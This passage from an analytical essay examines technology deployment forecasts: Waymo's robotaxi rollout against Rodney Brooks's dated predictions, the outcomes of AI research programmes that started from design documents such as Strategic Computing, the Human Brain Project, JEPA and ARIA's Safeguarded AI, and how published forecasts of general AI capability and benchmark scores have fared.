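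New cities need preparation too. Waymo makes detailed maps of an area and sends cars through it with human drivers before it lets passengers ride alone. Brooks saw such cars throughout 2025 between San Francisco and San Jose, and in November Waymo announced driverless service across the 260-square-mile corridor. Access also tends to grow in stages. In Dallas, Waymo admitted people from a waiting list in February 2026 and everyone else on 4 August, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported the first public rides in San Diego and Tampa on 2 September, and Waymo announced access for everyone there about six weeks later, on 14 October. Experience may be shortening the wait between limited and general access, though three cities are too few to establish a trend.

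Remote staff make an earlier launch possible because they can help when the car meets something it can't handle, but they also add to the cost. Brooks lists customer agents, a team that can give the car instructions, and gig workers who earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. He wrote that cars were believed to need human advice "every few miles", but the regulator's data show a much lower rate of 4.9 stops for remote assistance per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles. Brooks was repeating a belief rather than a measurement, though the regulator's count may leave out requests that staff answered without the car stopping.

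Regulators can delay or end a service. California did not approve Waymo's expansion to 18 counties until August 2026. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. Brooks says Cruise was not entirely open about its safety problems. GM suspended the service within weeks and gave up on it a year later. A working service can also move back down the readiness scale. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents and began to return to them at the end of July.

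A driverless taxi service that works may still cost too much to run. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard. The cars drove about 8.2 miles for each ride, though the average ride was only 4.25 miles. Alphabet's division for newer businesses, which includes Waymo and other companies, lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million. Those figures don't show Waymo's loss per ride, but they may help explain why GM and Ford stopped funding their driverless taxi projects.

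### Brooks's dates against the companies' dates

Brooks published his own forecasts on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. For most events, he gave the earliest year he thought they could happen.

| Event | Earliest year, according to Brooks | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis in a major US city with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix's suburbs in October 2020, with remote staff |
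| Robotaxis that people also drive themselves at other times, in ten major cities | 2025 | Not yet; Waymo's cars serve only as taxis |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 (and by 2031) | No city has plans to, as far as Brooks knows |
| Robotaxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 15 cities in October 2026 |
| Robotaxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major city | 2032 | Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in 2024 |

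Brooks was clearly too pessimistic about the last one. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date, but objected that people still helped the cars. In 2026 he agreed to count services with remote staff when grading his 50-city forecast. If the same rule applies to San Francisco, he was wrong by eight years. GM, Ford and Lyft, which had named dates between 2019 and 2021, were wrong about whose cars would do it, but their dates for the technology reaching a big city were three to five years too early, closer than Brooks's.

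He may also have been too pessimistic about Tesla, which he described in January 2026 as "not on a path to becoming a real service". Ten months later, Tesla offered rides without a monitor in seven cities, though on a small scale. He had hoped that a city would ban human drivers by 2031, but he now seriously doubts that this will happen.

The 50-city forecast will probably hold, but Brooks declared it correct early, using a count that was already too low. He assumed that Waymo would finish 2026 with ten cities and would need to grow fivefold in 2027. Starting from 15, it would need to grow a little over threefold. Waymo lists 15 more US cities as next, which would bring its total to only 30.

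Brooks's overall record looks better than the companies', partly because he made an easier kind of forecast. "Not before 2028" is still correct if the event happens decades later, just as "by 2021" is still correct if it happens years earlier. Someone who wrote "not before 2100" for every event would have a perfect score so far, but the forecasts would be useless for planning. A fairer comparison would use the year by which each side thought the event had a 50% chance of happening. Still, Brooks's record is much easier to learn from than the companies' renewed promises, because he had no cars to sell, wrote his dates down in advance and published his misses.

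### What carries over to other software

Developers can release most software unfinished and correct it later. A user who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can often notice and ignore it, and the developer can replace the model for everyone within days. Waymo also sends updates to its whole fleet, as it did after the power cut, but it can't undo an injury. Delays are therefore probably shorter for systems whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse than they have been for driverless cars. Tesla released unfinished software too, selling a system that drives under the owner's supervision years before it could offer a ride without a supervisor.

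The record of driverless car forecasts applies more closely to AI agents that act without review where mistakes have serious consequences. Waymo's cars needed remote assistance about four times per 100 rides, and a company could call its agent autonomous without disclosing that staff stepped in as often. Any stated deployment date should include the expected rate of human intervention.

Developers can demonstrate reliability more easily for software agents than for driverless cars. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 300,000 jobs without a disastrous error to show that an agent makes such an error in fewer than one in 100,000 jobs. The developer can run many of these jobs in parallel, while Waymo had to drive its miles on real roads. But test jobs include only the situations that somebody thought to include, and a citywide power cut is easy to overlook.

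Software also spreads faster than driverless cars. Waymo took six years to expand from one metropolitan area to 15, while a developer can release a new language model in most countries on the same day. Cars also tie the system to equipment that customers have already bought. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, Musk told shareholders that an older Tesla computer, installed in roughly four million cars, has a hardware fault that severely limits its memory speed. A software update cannot fix such a fault. A company that runs its model in its own data centres can replace the chips itself, so this kind of delay applies mainly to robots and to software that runs on people's own devices.

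## AI programmes that began with a design document

Some AI programmes began with a written plan for a system whose main parts nobody had built or joined together, whereas companies that promised driverless cars could at least put a car on a road and see where it failed. This section describes four such programmes, along with a Google chip that went from design to regular use in 15 months.

All five programmes are well known, so they can't be used to estimate how often a design becomes a working system. People write about programmes that were huge, failed embarrassingly or succeeded, while a design that its inventor drops after a year leaves almost no record. The cases are more useful for seeing which part of a design delayed the rest.

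### Strategic Computing

In *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, planned three machines: a vehicle that could scout enemy territory by itself, an assistant that would talk with a fighter pilot, and a system to help run a battle from an aircraft carrier. These machines needed vision, speech recognition, language understanding and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Those functions needed faster computers, which in turn needed new chips. DARPA drew up dated charts for each layer and linked them, so a late computer could delay the vehicle.

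In 1983 some expert systems already matched capable people at analysing a situation, and DARPA considered vision, speech and language software moderately developed. However, its planned autonomous land vehicle needed far more advanced software than existed at the time.

| | What the vehicle needed | What existed in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for vision | 10 to 100 billion instructions a second | 30 to 40 million in the most powerful conventional computers |
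| Rules in the navigation system | About 6,500 | About 2,000 in an average system |
| Rules applied per second | 7,000 | 50 to 100 |
| Weight, space and power | At most 500 pounds, 15 cubic feet and 1 kilowatt | 10 to 10,000 times as much |

Vision required computers roughly 250 to 3,300 times as fast as those available. DARPA had estimated this requirement by scaling up from laboratory experiments, so it was uncertain. If conventional computers doubled in speed every two years, they would reach it between about 1999 and 2007. DARPA was counting on parallel machines, which divide the work among many processors, to reach it much sooner. It expected the programme's spending to peak around 1990 and then fall as the programme reached its goals.

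DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle made its first public run in 1985, following about a kilometre of road at roughly 3 km/h. By 1987 it could drive at about 20 km/h on a road and had crossed some 600 metres of rough ground at 3 km/h. DARPA had imagined a vehicle that could cover 50 kilometres across country and reach 60 km/h. Computer vision was the main obstacle. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history of the programme, describes software so sensitive to sunlight and shadow that it could find the edge of the road in one test and lose it in the next. DARPA ended the vehicle project in the late 1980s.

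In October 2005 a Stanford University car won a DARPA race by driving 212 kilometres through the desert in just under seven hours. That was 22 years after the plan, which is within the range given by the computing arithmetic. The match is partly a coincidence, because the Stanford team also had satellite positioning, better laser sensors and software that learned from examples, and its car didn't have to scout.

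Speech recognition went much better. The targets included real-time understanding of 10,000 words in an office or 500 in a noisy place, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. By 1988 a system at Carnegie Mellon University could recognise continuous speech from any speaker with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. By the end of 1992 DARPA was testing research systems on newspaper sentences with vocabularies of 5,000 and 20,000 words. The speakers were reading aloud, and many of the systems ran slower than real time, so the office target was close but not met.

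Of the other two applications, the pilot's assistant ran in simulators but never entered service, while the Navy used an expert system from the programme to help plan ship movements at its Pacific Fleet headquarters.

DARPA also planned to supply researchers with a new generation of Lisp machines, computers built for AI programs, from the 1987 financial year. One kind was to be ten times faster than existing models. But ordinary workstations improved so quickly that by the end of the decade few people wanted a specialised machine, and this part of the plan became unnecessary.

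The programme lasted ten years and cost a billion dollars, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the Roland and Shiman history, suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature. Even in 1983, anyone could have calculated the shortfall in computing power from the plan's own figures.

DARPA warned that its charts were not a closed, PERT-style schedule. It said it was planning a range of technology and would leave room for whatever opportunities came up. This is a sensible way to run research, but it makes it almost impossible to say whether the programme as a whole is late. Only the specific targets, such as the vehicle's speed and the size of a vocabulary, can be assessed.

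### The Human Brain Project

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a conference in Oxford that scientists could build a working model of the human brain within ten years. His group in Lausanne could then simulate about 10,000 neurons from a young rat's cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion, so the number of simulated neurons would have had to double roughly every five months for a decade.

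The Human Brain Project's design document was a 2012 report to the European Commission. It proposed six linked platforms: for organising data about the brain, brain simulation, supercomputing, medical records, brain-like computer chips, and virtual robots that simulated brains could control. The Commission chose the project as a flagship research programme, with a planned budget of about €1.2 billion over ten years. Work began in October 2013, which in effect moved the end of the ten years from 2019 to 2023.

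Within a year, hundreds of neuroscientists had signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management. In 2015 the project replaced the small executive board that Markram had helped lead, and it moved further towards providing shared tools for brain research. That year Markram's group published its most detailed simulation, which contained about 31,000 rat neurons, three times as many as in 2009.

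The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, having spent about €600 million without producing a working model of a human brain. It did produce a detailed brain atlas, a set of online research services and two kinds of brain-like computer. One of these computers, at the University of Manchester, has a million processor cores and is based on a design that researchers there began years before the project.

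The smaller budget and the quarrels over management surely did some harm, but the missing data would probably have prevented a faithful model anyway. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, roughly a millionth of a brain, with about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections. The map shows only where the connections are. A simulation also requires data on how each one behaves, which no supercomputer could have supplied in 2019.

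Markram's claim also had no agreed test. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have since simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, using a much simpler model of each neuron. Hardly anyone would say that this fulfils Markram's prediction.

### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* in June 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. The paper describes a machine that plans by predicting the results of its actions. A perception module summarises the current state of the world, and a world model predicts how that state would change after each possible action. A cost module scores the predicted results. An actor searches for the actions with the best score, a short-term memory keeps track of states, and a configurator adjusts the other five modules for each task.

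The main technical idea is to predict summaries instead of every detail. A model that predicts each pixel of a video wastes computation on details such as the movement of leaves, while one that predicts a summary can leave them out. LeCun calls this design a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). No system with all six modules existed in 2022. The paper gave no dates and left open how the configurator would learn to break a task into smaller goals.

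Meta then built part of the design, releasing about one model a year. I-JEPA (2023) learned to predict summaries of hidden parts of images, and V-JEPA (2024) did the same for video. V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from over a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings. It could then control arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. The table compares V-JEPA 2 with the 2022 design.

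| Module | Closest equivalent in V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|
| Perception | A working video model |
| World model | Predicts the results of an arm's movements over short periods |
| Cost | A simple substitute: how far the predicted state is from a picture of the goal |
| Actor | A standard search through possible movements |
| Short-term memory | Little beyond the most recent frames |
| Configurator | None |

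The robot picked up and placed unfamiliar objects successfully 65% to 80% of the time. For these longer tasks, though, the researchers gave it pictures of the intermediate steps, doing by hand the job that LeCun had assigned to the configurator.

Later JEPA papers have mostly improved the modules that already worked. LeJEPA (2025) simplifies training, and VL-JEPA (2025) connects the predictions to language. By the rule that a system is only as mature as its least mature component, the complete design is still near the bottom of the readiness scale, even though outsiders can download and test its perception module.

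LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Smith (2025) reported that it aimed to build world models that understand physics and have persistent memory. The company launched in January 2026, and Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* describes it as committed to publishing its research. Two months later it had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Investors were mainly funding a design and the people behind it.

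AMI's public statements about timing have been cautious. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said when it raised the money that it was not the kind of start-up that could release a product in three months. According to *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI*, an unsigned copy of an interview, LeCun said the first models would come quickly but most people wouldn't notice them. The company would begin with partners such as Toyota and Samsung and eventually build a "universal world model". None of these statements gives a date that anyone could check. The models in the table came from Meta, so they are evidence about the design but not about how fast AMI works.

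LeCun has been more definite about when the current kind of language model will be replaced. In January 2025 he predicted that something better would take its place as the core of AI systems within three to five years, which puts the deadline between January 2028 and January 2030. The replacement could come from another laboratory and use none of the six modules, so LeCun could be right about the date even if the 2022 design is never finished.

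### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, is spending £59 million on a programme to give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) set out the original design, which he called a gatekeeper. AI models would first help experts write a mathematical model of a system, such as an electricity grid, and set a limit on acceptable harm. Other AI models would search for a proof that a controller for the grid stays within the limit, and a small trusted program would check the proof. Meanwhile, a training process would adapt the controller until a proof was possible.

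One example of a limit in Dalrymple is, in simplified form,

P(someone comes to harm with the AI controller, but would not have if it did nothing) < 1/10,000.

The proof applies to the mathematical model, not the grid itself. If the experts omit from the model a way that a power line can fail, the controller can pass the proof check and still black out a city. Human review of the model is therefore as important as the proof checker, and much harder to automate.

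Parts of the method already worked at the start, but only for small programs. Researchers had proved the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. An earlier DARPA programme had used such software to protect vehicles, including a helicopter, from hackers. Nobody had done anything similar for an AI controller running a national grid.

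The design divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA had nine teams working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals from that June, gave dates for all three strands.

| Planned date | Milestone | What happened to it |
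|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | One new organisation receives £18 million to do the machine learning | ARIA cancelled the award in autumn 2025 |
| July 2026 | ARIA narrows the applications to two to four areas | ARIA cancelled the next round for physical systems and chose cybersecurity |
| September 2026 | Theorists hand over a full specification of the modelling language | ARIA kept the tools strand and widened its scope |
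| August or September 2027 | Software teams finish the tools | As above |
| End of 2027 | Application teams deliver products or real pilots | Cybersecurity projects run until November 2027 |

The schedule was tight even before the changes. The application teams would have received the finished tools three or four months before they had to deliver, though they could have worked with early versions. The machine learning organisation also had to approve the tool builders' requirements in May 2026, at most five months after it began work.

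ARIA explained the first cancellation in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, so ordinary commercial models would soon be able to do most of what the £18 million was meant to pay for. He already thought ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants. After a colleague asked why they didn't just stop, ARIA did so and put the £18 million into the tools instead.

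The programme next dropped its physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, this was because fast progress had disproved one of the programme's assumptions, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The gatekeeper was partly meant as a safer way to give people access to such models. In the revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that an international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, had by then replaced Dalrymple as director.

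These explanations come from ARIA, which might prefer them to an admission that the applicants were weak or the plan too ambitious. But the main one has some independent support. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the cybersecurity call, cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications in which off-the-shelf language models had to write programs and prove them correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. The tasks are much smaller than an operating system, but the models needed no special training for them.

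Under the new plan, teams commit to much less at a time. They work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one week for an independent team to attack it, and one week to review the results and choose the next target. ARIA has funded eight projects with £22 million. A team that starts in September 2026 could complete about eight cycles, and it would lose two months rather than two years if it chose an overambitious target.

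The programme's end date has stayed at the end of 2027, so someone who checked only that date would see no slip, even though the planned products for energy or transport have given way to secure software. Some weapons programmes also kept their final dates while the work fell behind, but the cause here was different. General models overtook the machine learning strand before it began, much as ordinary workstations overtook DARPA's Lisp machines. A forecaster who expects rapid AI progress should therefore allow more for the possibility that progress elsewhere will stop a design from being built.

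### Google's first Tensor Processing Unit

In 2013 Google's engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company might have to double the computing capacity of its data centres. In response, they developed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running neural networks. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi et al., 2017) reports that the team designed, verified, built and deployed it in 15 months. The TPU ran Google's networks about 15 to 30 times faster than the ordinary processors and graphics chips of the time.

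The first TPU mainly multiplied large grids of numbers. It had 65,536 small multipliers arranged in a systolic array, in which each unit passes its results directly to its neighbour. Computer scientists had known about such arrays since the late 1970s. The chip could run a neural network but not train one, so the engineers could leave out everything needed only for training.

The engineers also made choices to avoid delay. The TPU plugged into Google's existing servers much as a graphics card does, and the server sent it instructions, so the team didn't have to design a complete computer. They accepted slower memory, although faster memory could have roughly tripled the chip's speed. Google was already running the same networks on other processors, so the team had real programs to test the chip with and known answers to check its results against.

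The 15 months don't include some earlier thinking, since people at Google had considered building such chips as early as 2006. Ford's voice controls, which arrived on time, had a similarly long history. Google hasn't published how long it first planned the project to take, so nobody can calculate a schedule ratio. It announced the chip in May 2016, after using it in its data centres for about a year, so outsiders never had a target date to judge.

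### Unproven parts, separate tests and narrow goals

| Programme | Parts still unproven at the start | Could people test the parts alone? | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing | Vision at driving speed, large expert systems, new computers | Mostly | Broad, with three applications |
| Human Brain Project | Data on how neurons connect and behave, simulation at full scale | The tools yes, the brain model hardly | Very broad |
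| LeCun's 2022 design | Most of the six modules, and all of them together | Perception and prediction yes, the configurator no | Very broad |
| Safeguarded AI | Models of large real systems, proofs at that scale, controllers that allow proofs | The proofs yes, the models of the world only partly | Broad, then narrower |
| First TPU | One new chip based on a known idea | Yes | Narrow |

The TPU had the fewest unproven parts, the easiest tests and the narrowest goal, so its quick development doesn't show which of the three mattered most. Google's ample money and urgent need may also have helped. Comparing parts of the same programme is better because they share a funder and a period. One example is the GAO's finding that immature components caused most of one helicopter's problems.

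DARPA's speech recognition systems were easier to test than its vehicle. Researchers could run a speech system on recordings, count the wrong words and try again the next day. The vehicle needed vision, navigation and a fast enough computer to work together outdoors, and researchers couldn't always tell from a failed run which part was at fault. Speech may have been the easier problem, but researchers could also learn from many more attempts. The modules in LeCun's design differ in the same way. Researchers can score a perception module on a standard set of videos, but they can't test the configurator until the modules it configures work.

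A separate test is less useful if it leaves out the difficult part. The Human Brain Project could check that its computers ran a simulation correctly, but not that the simulation behaved like a brain. A proof checker in Safeguarded AI can confirm every step of a proof even if the grid model it relies on differs from the real grid. In both programmes, the hardest thing to verify was whether the model matched the real world, and better software alone would not have provided the missing measurements.

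Narrow goals help partly because they make it clear when the work is finished. They also let engineers leave things out, as Google did with training. A broad programme can become narrower later, but then the original date no longer applies to what was first promised. The Human Brain Project delivered research tools instead of a brain simulation, and Safeguarded AI now plans secure software instead of grid controllers. Both results may be worth having, but anyone waiting for the brain simulation or the grid controllers should count the original date as missed or withdrawn.

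It is safer to ask for a separate date for each part of a new architecture than to rely on one date for the whole. The perception module of LeCun's design was running within about a year of the paper, while the configurator had no published method on which to base a date. Raff failed to rebuild about a third of the methods he tried, even though they were modest and had already worked for their inventors. A part that has never worked for anyone should be considered less likely to work than those methods, and a date for the complete system can't be more reliable than the date for that part.

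## Forecasts of general capability and how they turned out

Some stated dates give the year when machines will reach general capability (matching skilled people at most intellectual work), regardless of who builds them or how they work. People have published such dates since the 1950s, and many of the early ones were far too soon. Since 2021, though, forecasters have often underestimated AI's scores on particular tests, so it is no longer safe to assume that an AI forecast is too optimistic.

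### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions about AI that two other researchers had collected by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, or the year to which they assigned a 50% probability.

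Of the predictions labelled as expert, 21 of 62 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage, and that recent predictions might well contain the same errors as the failed ones.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for who was an expert. The column they had used recorded how each person reached a date, and marked predictions that relied on "expert authority" instead of a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and several others were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and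 Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because they had published their data.

Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by what people actually worked on.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
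| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups' forecasts differ, though each group is small. People who work on general AI expect it soonest, perhaps because they know more about it or because optimists are more likely to choose the job.

The comparison with failed predictions has a different flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, half of the failed predictions would be ten-year predictions and only a sixth would be thirty-year ones, because short predictions fail first. A set of failures will contain too many short predictions, so its resemblance to the full set is weak evidence about whether recent forecasts are wrong.

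Even a real cluster of forecasts at 20 years would not prove that the predictors knew nothing, because repeating that forecast can be reasonable. If the chance of reaching human-level AI were 3.4% every year, the median wait would be 20 years (0.966 to the power of 20 is about 0.5), and it would still be 20 years a decade later if no such machine had been built. But someone who gave that forecast in both 1970 and 2010 had apparently learned nothing about the date from 40 years of research.

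### Public statements and surveys

Early AI researchers have a reputation for wild optimism, which some of them deserved. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress by 1978. In 1965 he thought an "ultraintelligent machine" was more likely than not before 2000, and by 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years.

Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources for other famous examples and found them shakier. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, but on the same page he expected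 people to keep an advantage in many kinds of work.

Respondents to the one survey from that period were much more cautious. In 1972 Donald Michie polled British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. By Muehlhauser's account, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the median at fifty years, or 2022, which was further off than in almost any survey since. The figure is rough, because respondents had only about five options and apparently none between 20 and 50 years. Still, 63 people answered, while the collection of public predictions held only eleven others from before 1980.

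The same difference appears in later decades. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares public statements with surveys of similar people, and the surveys' median dates are roughly a decade later. People with an exciting date are more likely to announce it. The collection is also less varied than its size suggests, since about 70% of the forecasts Muehlhauser examined came from the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Developers also choose whether to announce a date, so their stated dates may be earlier than those their own engineers would give anonymously.

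Small changes in a survey's wording can change the answers a lot. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked 170 people in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most professions as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. In a larger survey in 2023, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the median date for a 50% chance was 2116.

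*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this 69-year gap to the time needed to put machines to work. However, the survey asked when automation would be feasible, not when employers would adopt it. An occupation is made of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and most of the gap probably comes from how the questions were worded. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey a year before. Surveys are a poor basis for choosing a year, though they are a fair guide to which way opinion is moving.

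### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts of test scores are much easier to grade than forecasts of "human-level AI". In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four tests. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, a level they had not expected before 2025. Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting group about $2,500 to predict the 2026 score, and 50.3% was already near the top quarter of the group's range for that year.

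The 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline, so the forecasters would have looked far more accurate if the contest had closed a day earlier. But they overestimated progress on one test, which measured how well systems recognise images altered to fool them.

Some forecasters corrected themselves quickly. Steinhardt and the forecasting site Metaculus both published ranges for the June 2023 MATH result, which was 69.6%, close to the middle of Steinhardt's range. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the original contest's forecasters were again much too low on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects.

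The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a tournament that began in 2022 with 169 participants, made up of subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records on other questions). In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four such AI results, the superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

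The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become cheaper than it did, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Mathematics has produced the largest surprises. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of experts gave AI at most a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it at least 81%. A proof made with AI settled one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Armstrong and Sotala had used the hypothesis in 2012 as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict.

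More recent forecasts of test scores have been more accurate. At the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers, predicted results for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the outcomes.

| What they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
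| Fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Half of these forecasters expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, yet they underestimated what customers would pay for AI by almost half. Those with later dates for general capability predicted the scores about as accurately as those with earlier dates, so we can't yet tell whose date to trust from how well they predict next year's scores.

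Scores on new tests can also rise very quickly. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, places a system in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. The leading models scored under 1% at first. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup. Test designers look for tasks that current models fail, so a very low first score is no evidence that the next 70 points will take years.

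Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares expert forecasts from 2016 with later events. Machines learned to write simple sorting programs about five years earlier than forecast, but progress on physical tasks has been slower. Experts expected machines to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, and machines still could not do so when the article appeared.

### Graded scenarios and scorecards

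*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, describes AI taking over all coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. Its writers disagreed about the date. Eli Lifland, one of them, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Lifland's own median for full automation of coding is in the early 2030s.

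The scenario's final dates haven't arrived, but its writers have checked many of its predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that progress ran at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace. For instance, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on the software test by mid-2025, but the best system had reached only 80.9% by the end of the year.

Simple division roughly reproduces the delay that the slower pace implies. The scenario allowed about 1.75 years from publication to the start of the final acceleration. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the wait becomes 1.75 ÷ 0.65, or 2.7 years, which moves the start to late 2027 and superintelligence to mid-2029. The writers expect computing power and staff to grow more slowly from now on, so they moved both dates again, to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Counting each prediction separately instead of by category gives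 a higher median pace of 84%, which would delay the start only to about May 2027.

Kokotajlo's date has since moved earlier, back toward the original. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A later update from the project shortened the dates slightly again. Because the forecast has moved in both directions as evidence arrived, it is more believable than if it had only been pushed later.

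*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, made a similar case a year earlier. Its main claim was that models able to "do the work of an AI researcher/engineer" by 2027 were "strikingly plausible". That deadline is still a year away. Aschenbrenner also expected machines to overtake college graduates by 2025 or 2026. They have done so on most written tests, but it is much less clear that they have in whole jobs. Spending on data centres has grown even faster than he projected. He was wrong to expect openly available models to fade, because the best Chinese ones are only months behind the leaders.

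The State of AI Report (2026), which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes each year, has the longest record, with about ten predictions per edition for the next twelve months. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 (48%) came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. Counting each partial success as half raises the success rate to 57%. Many of the failed predictions came true later. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion training one model within a year, which happened after the deadline. With the same half credit, the success rate was 75% for predictions about products and company behaviour, and 38% each for investment deals and geopolitics.

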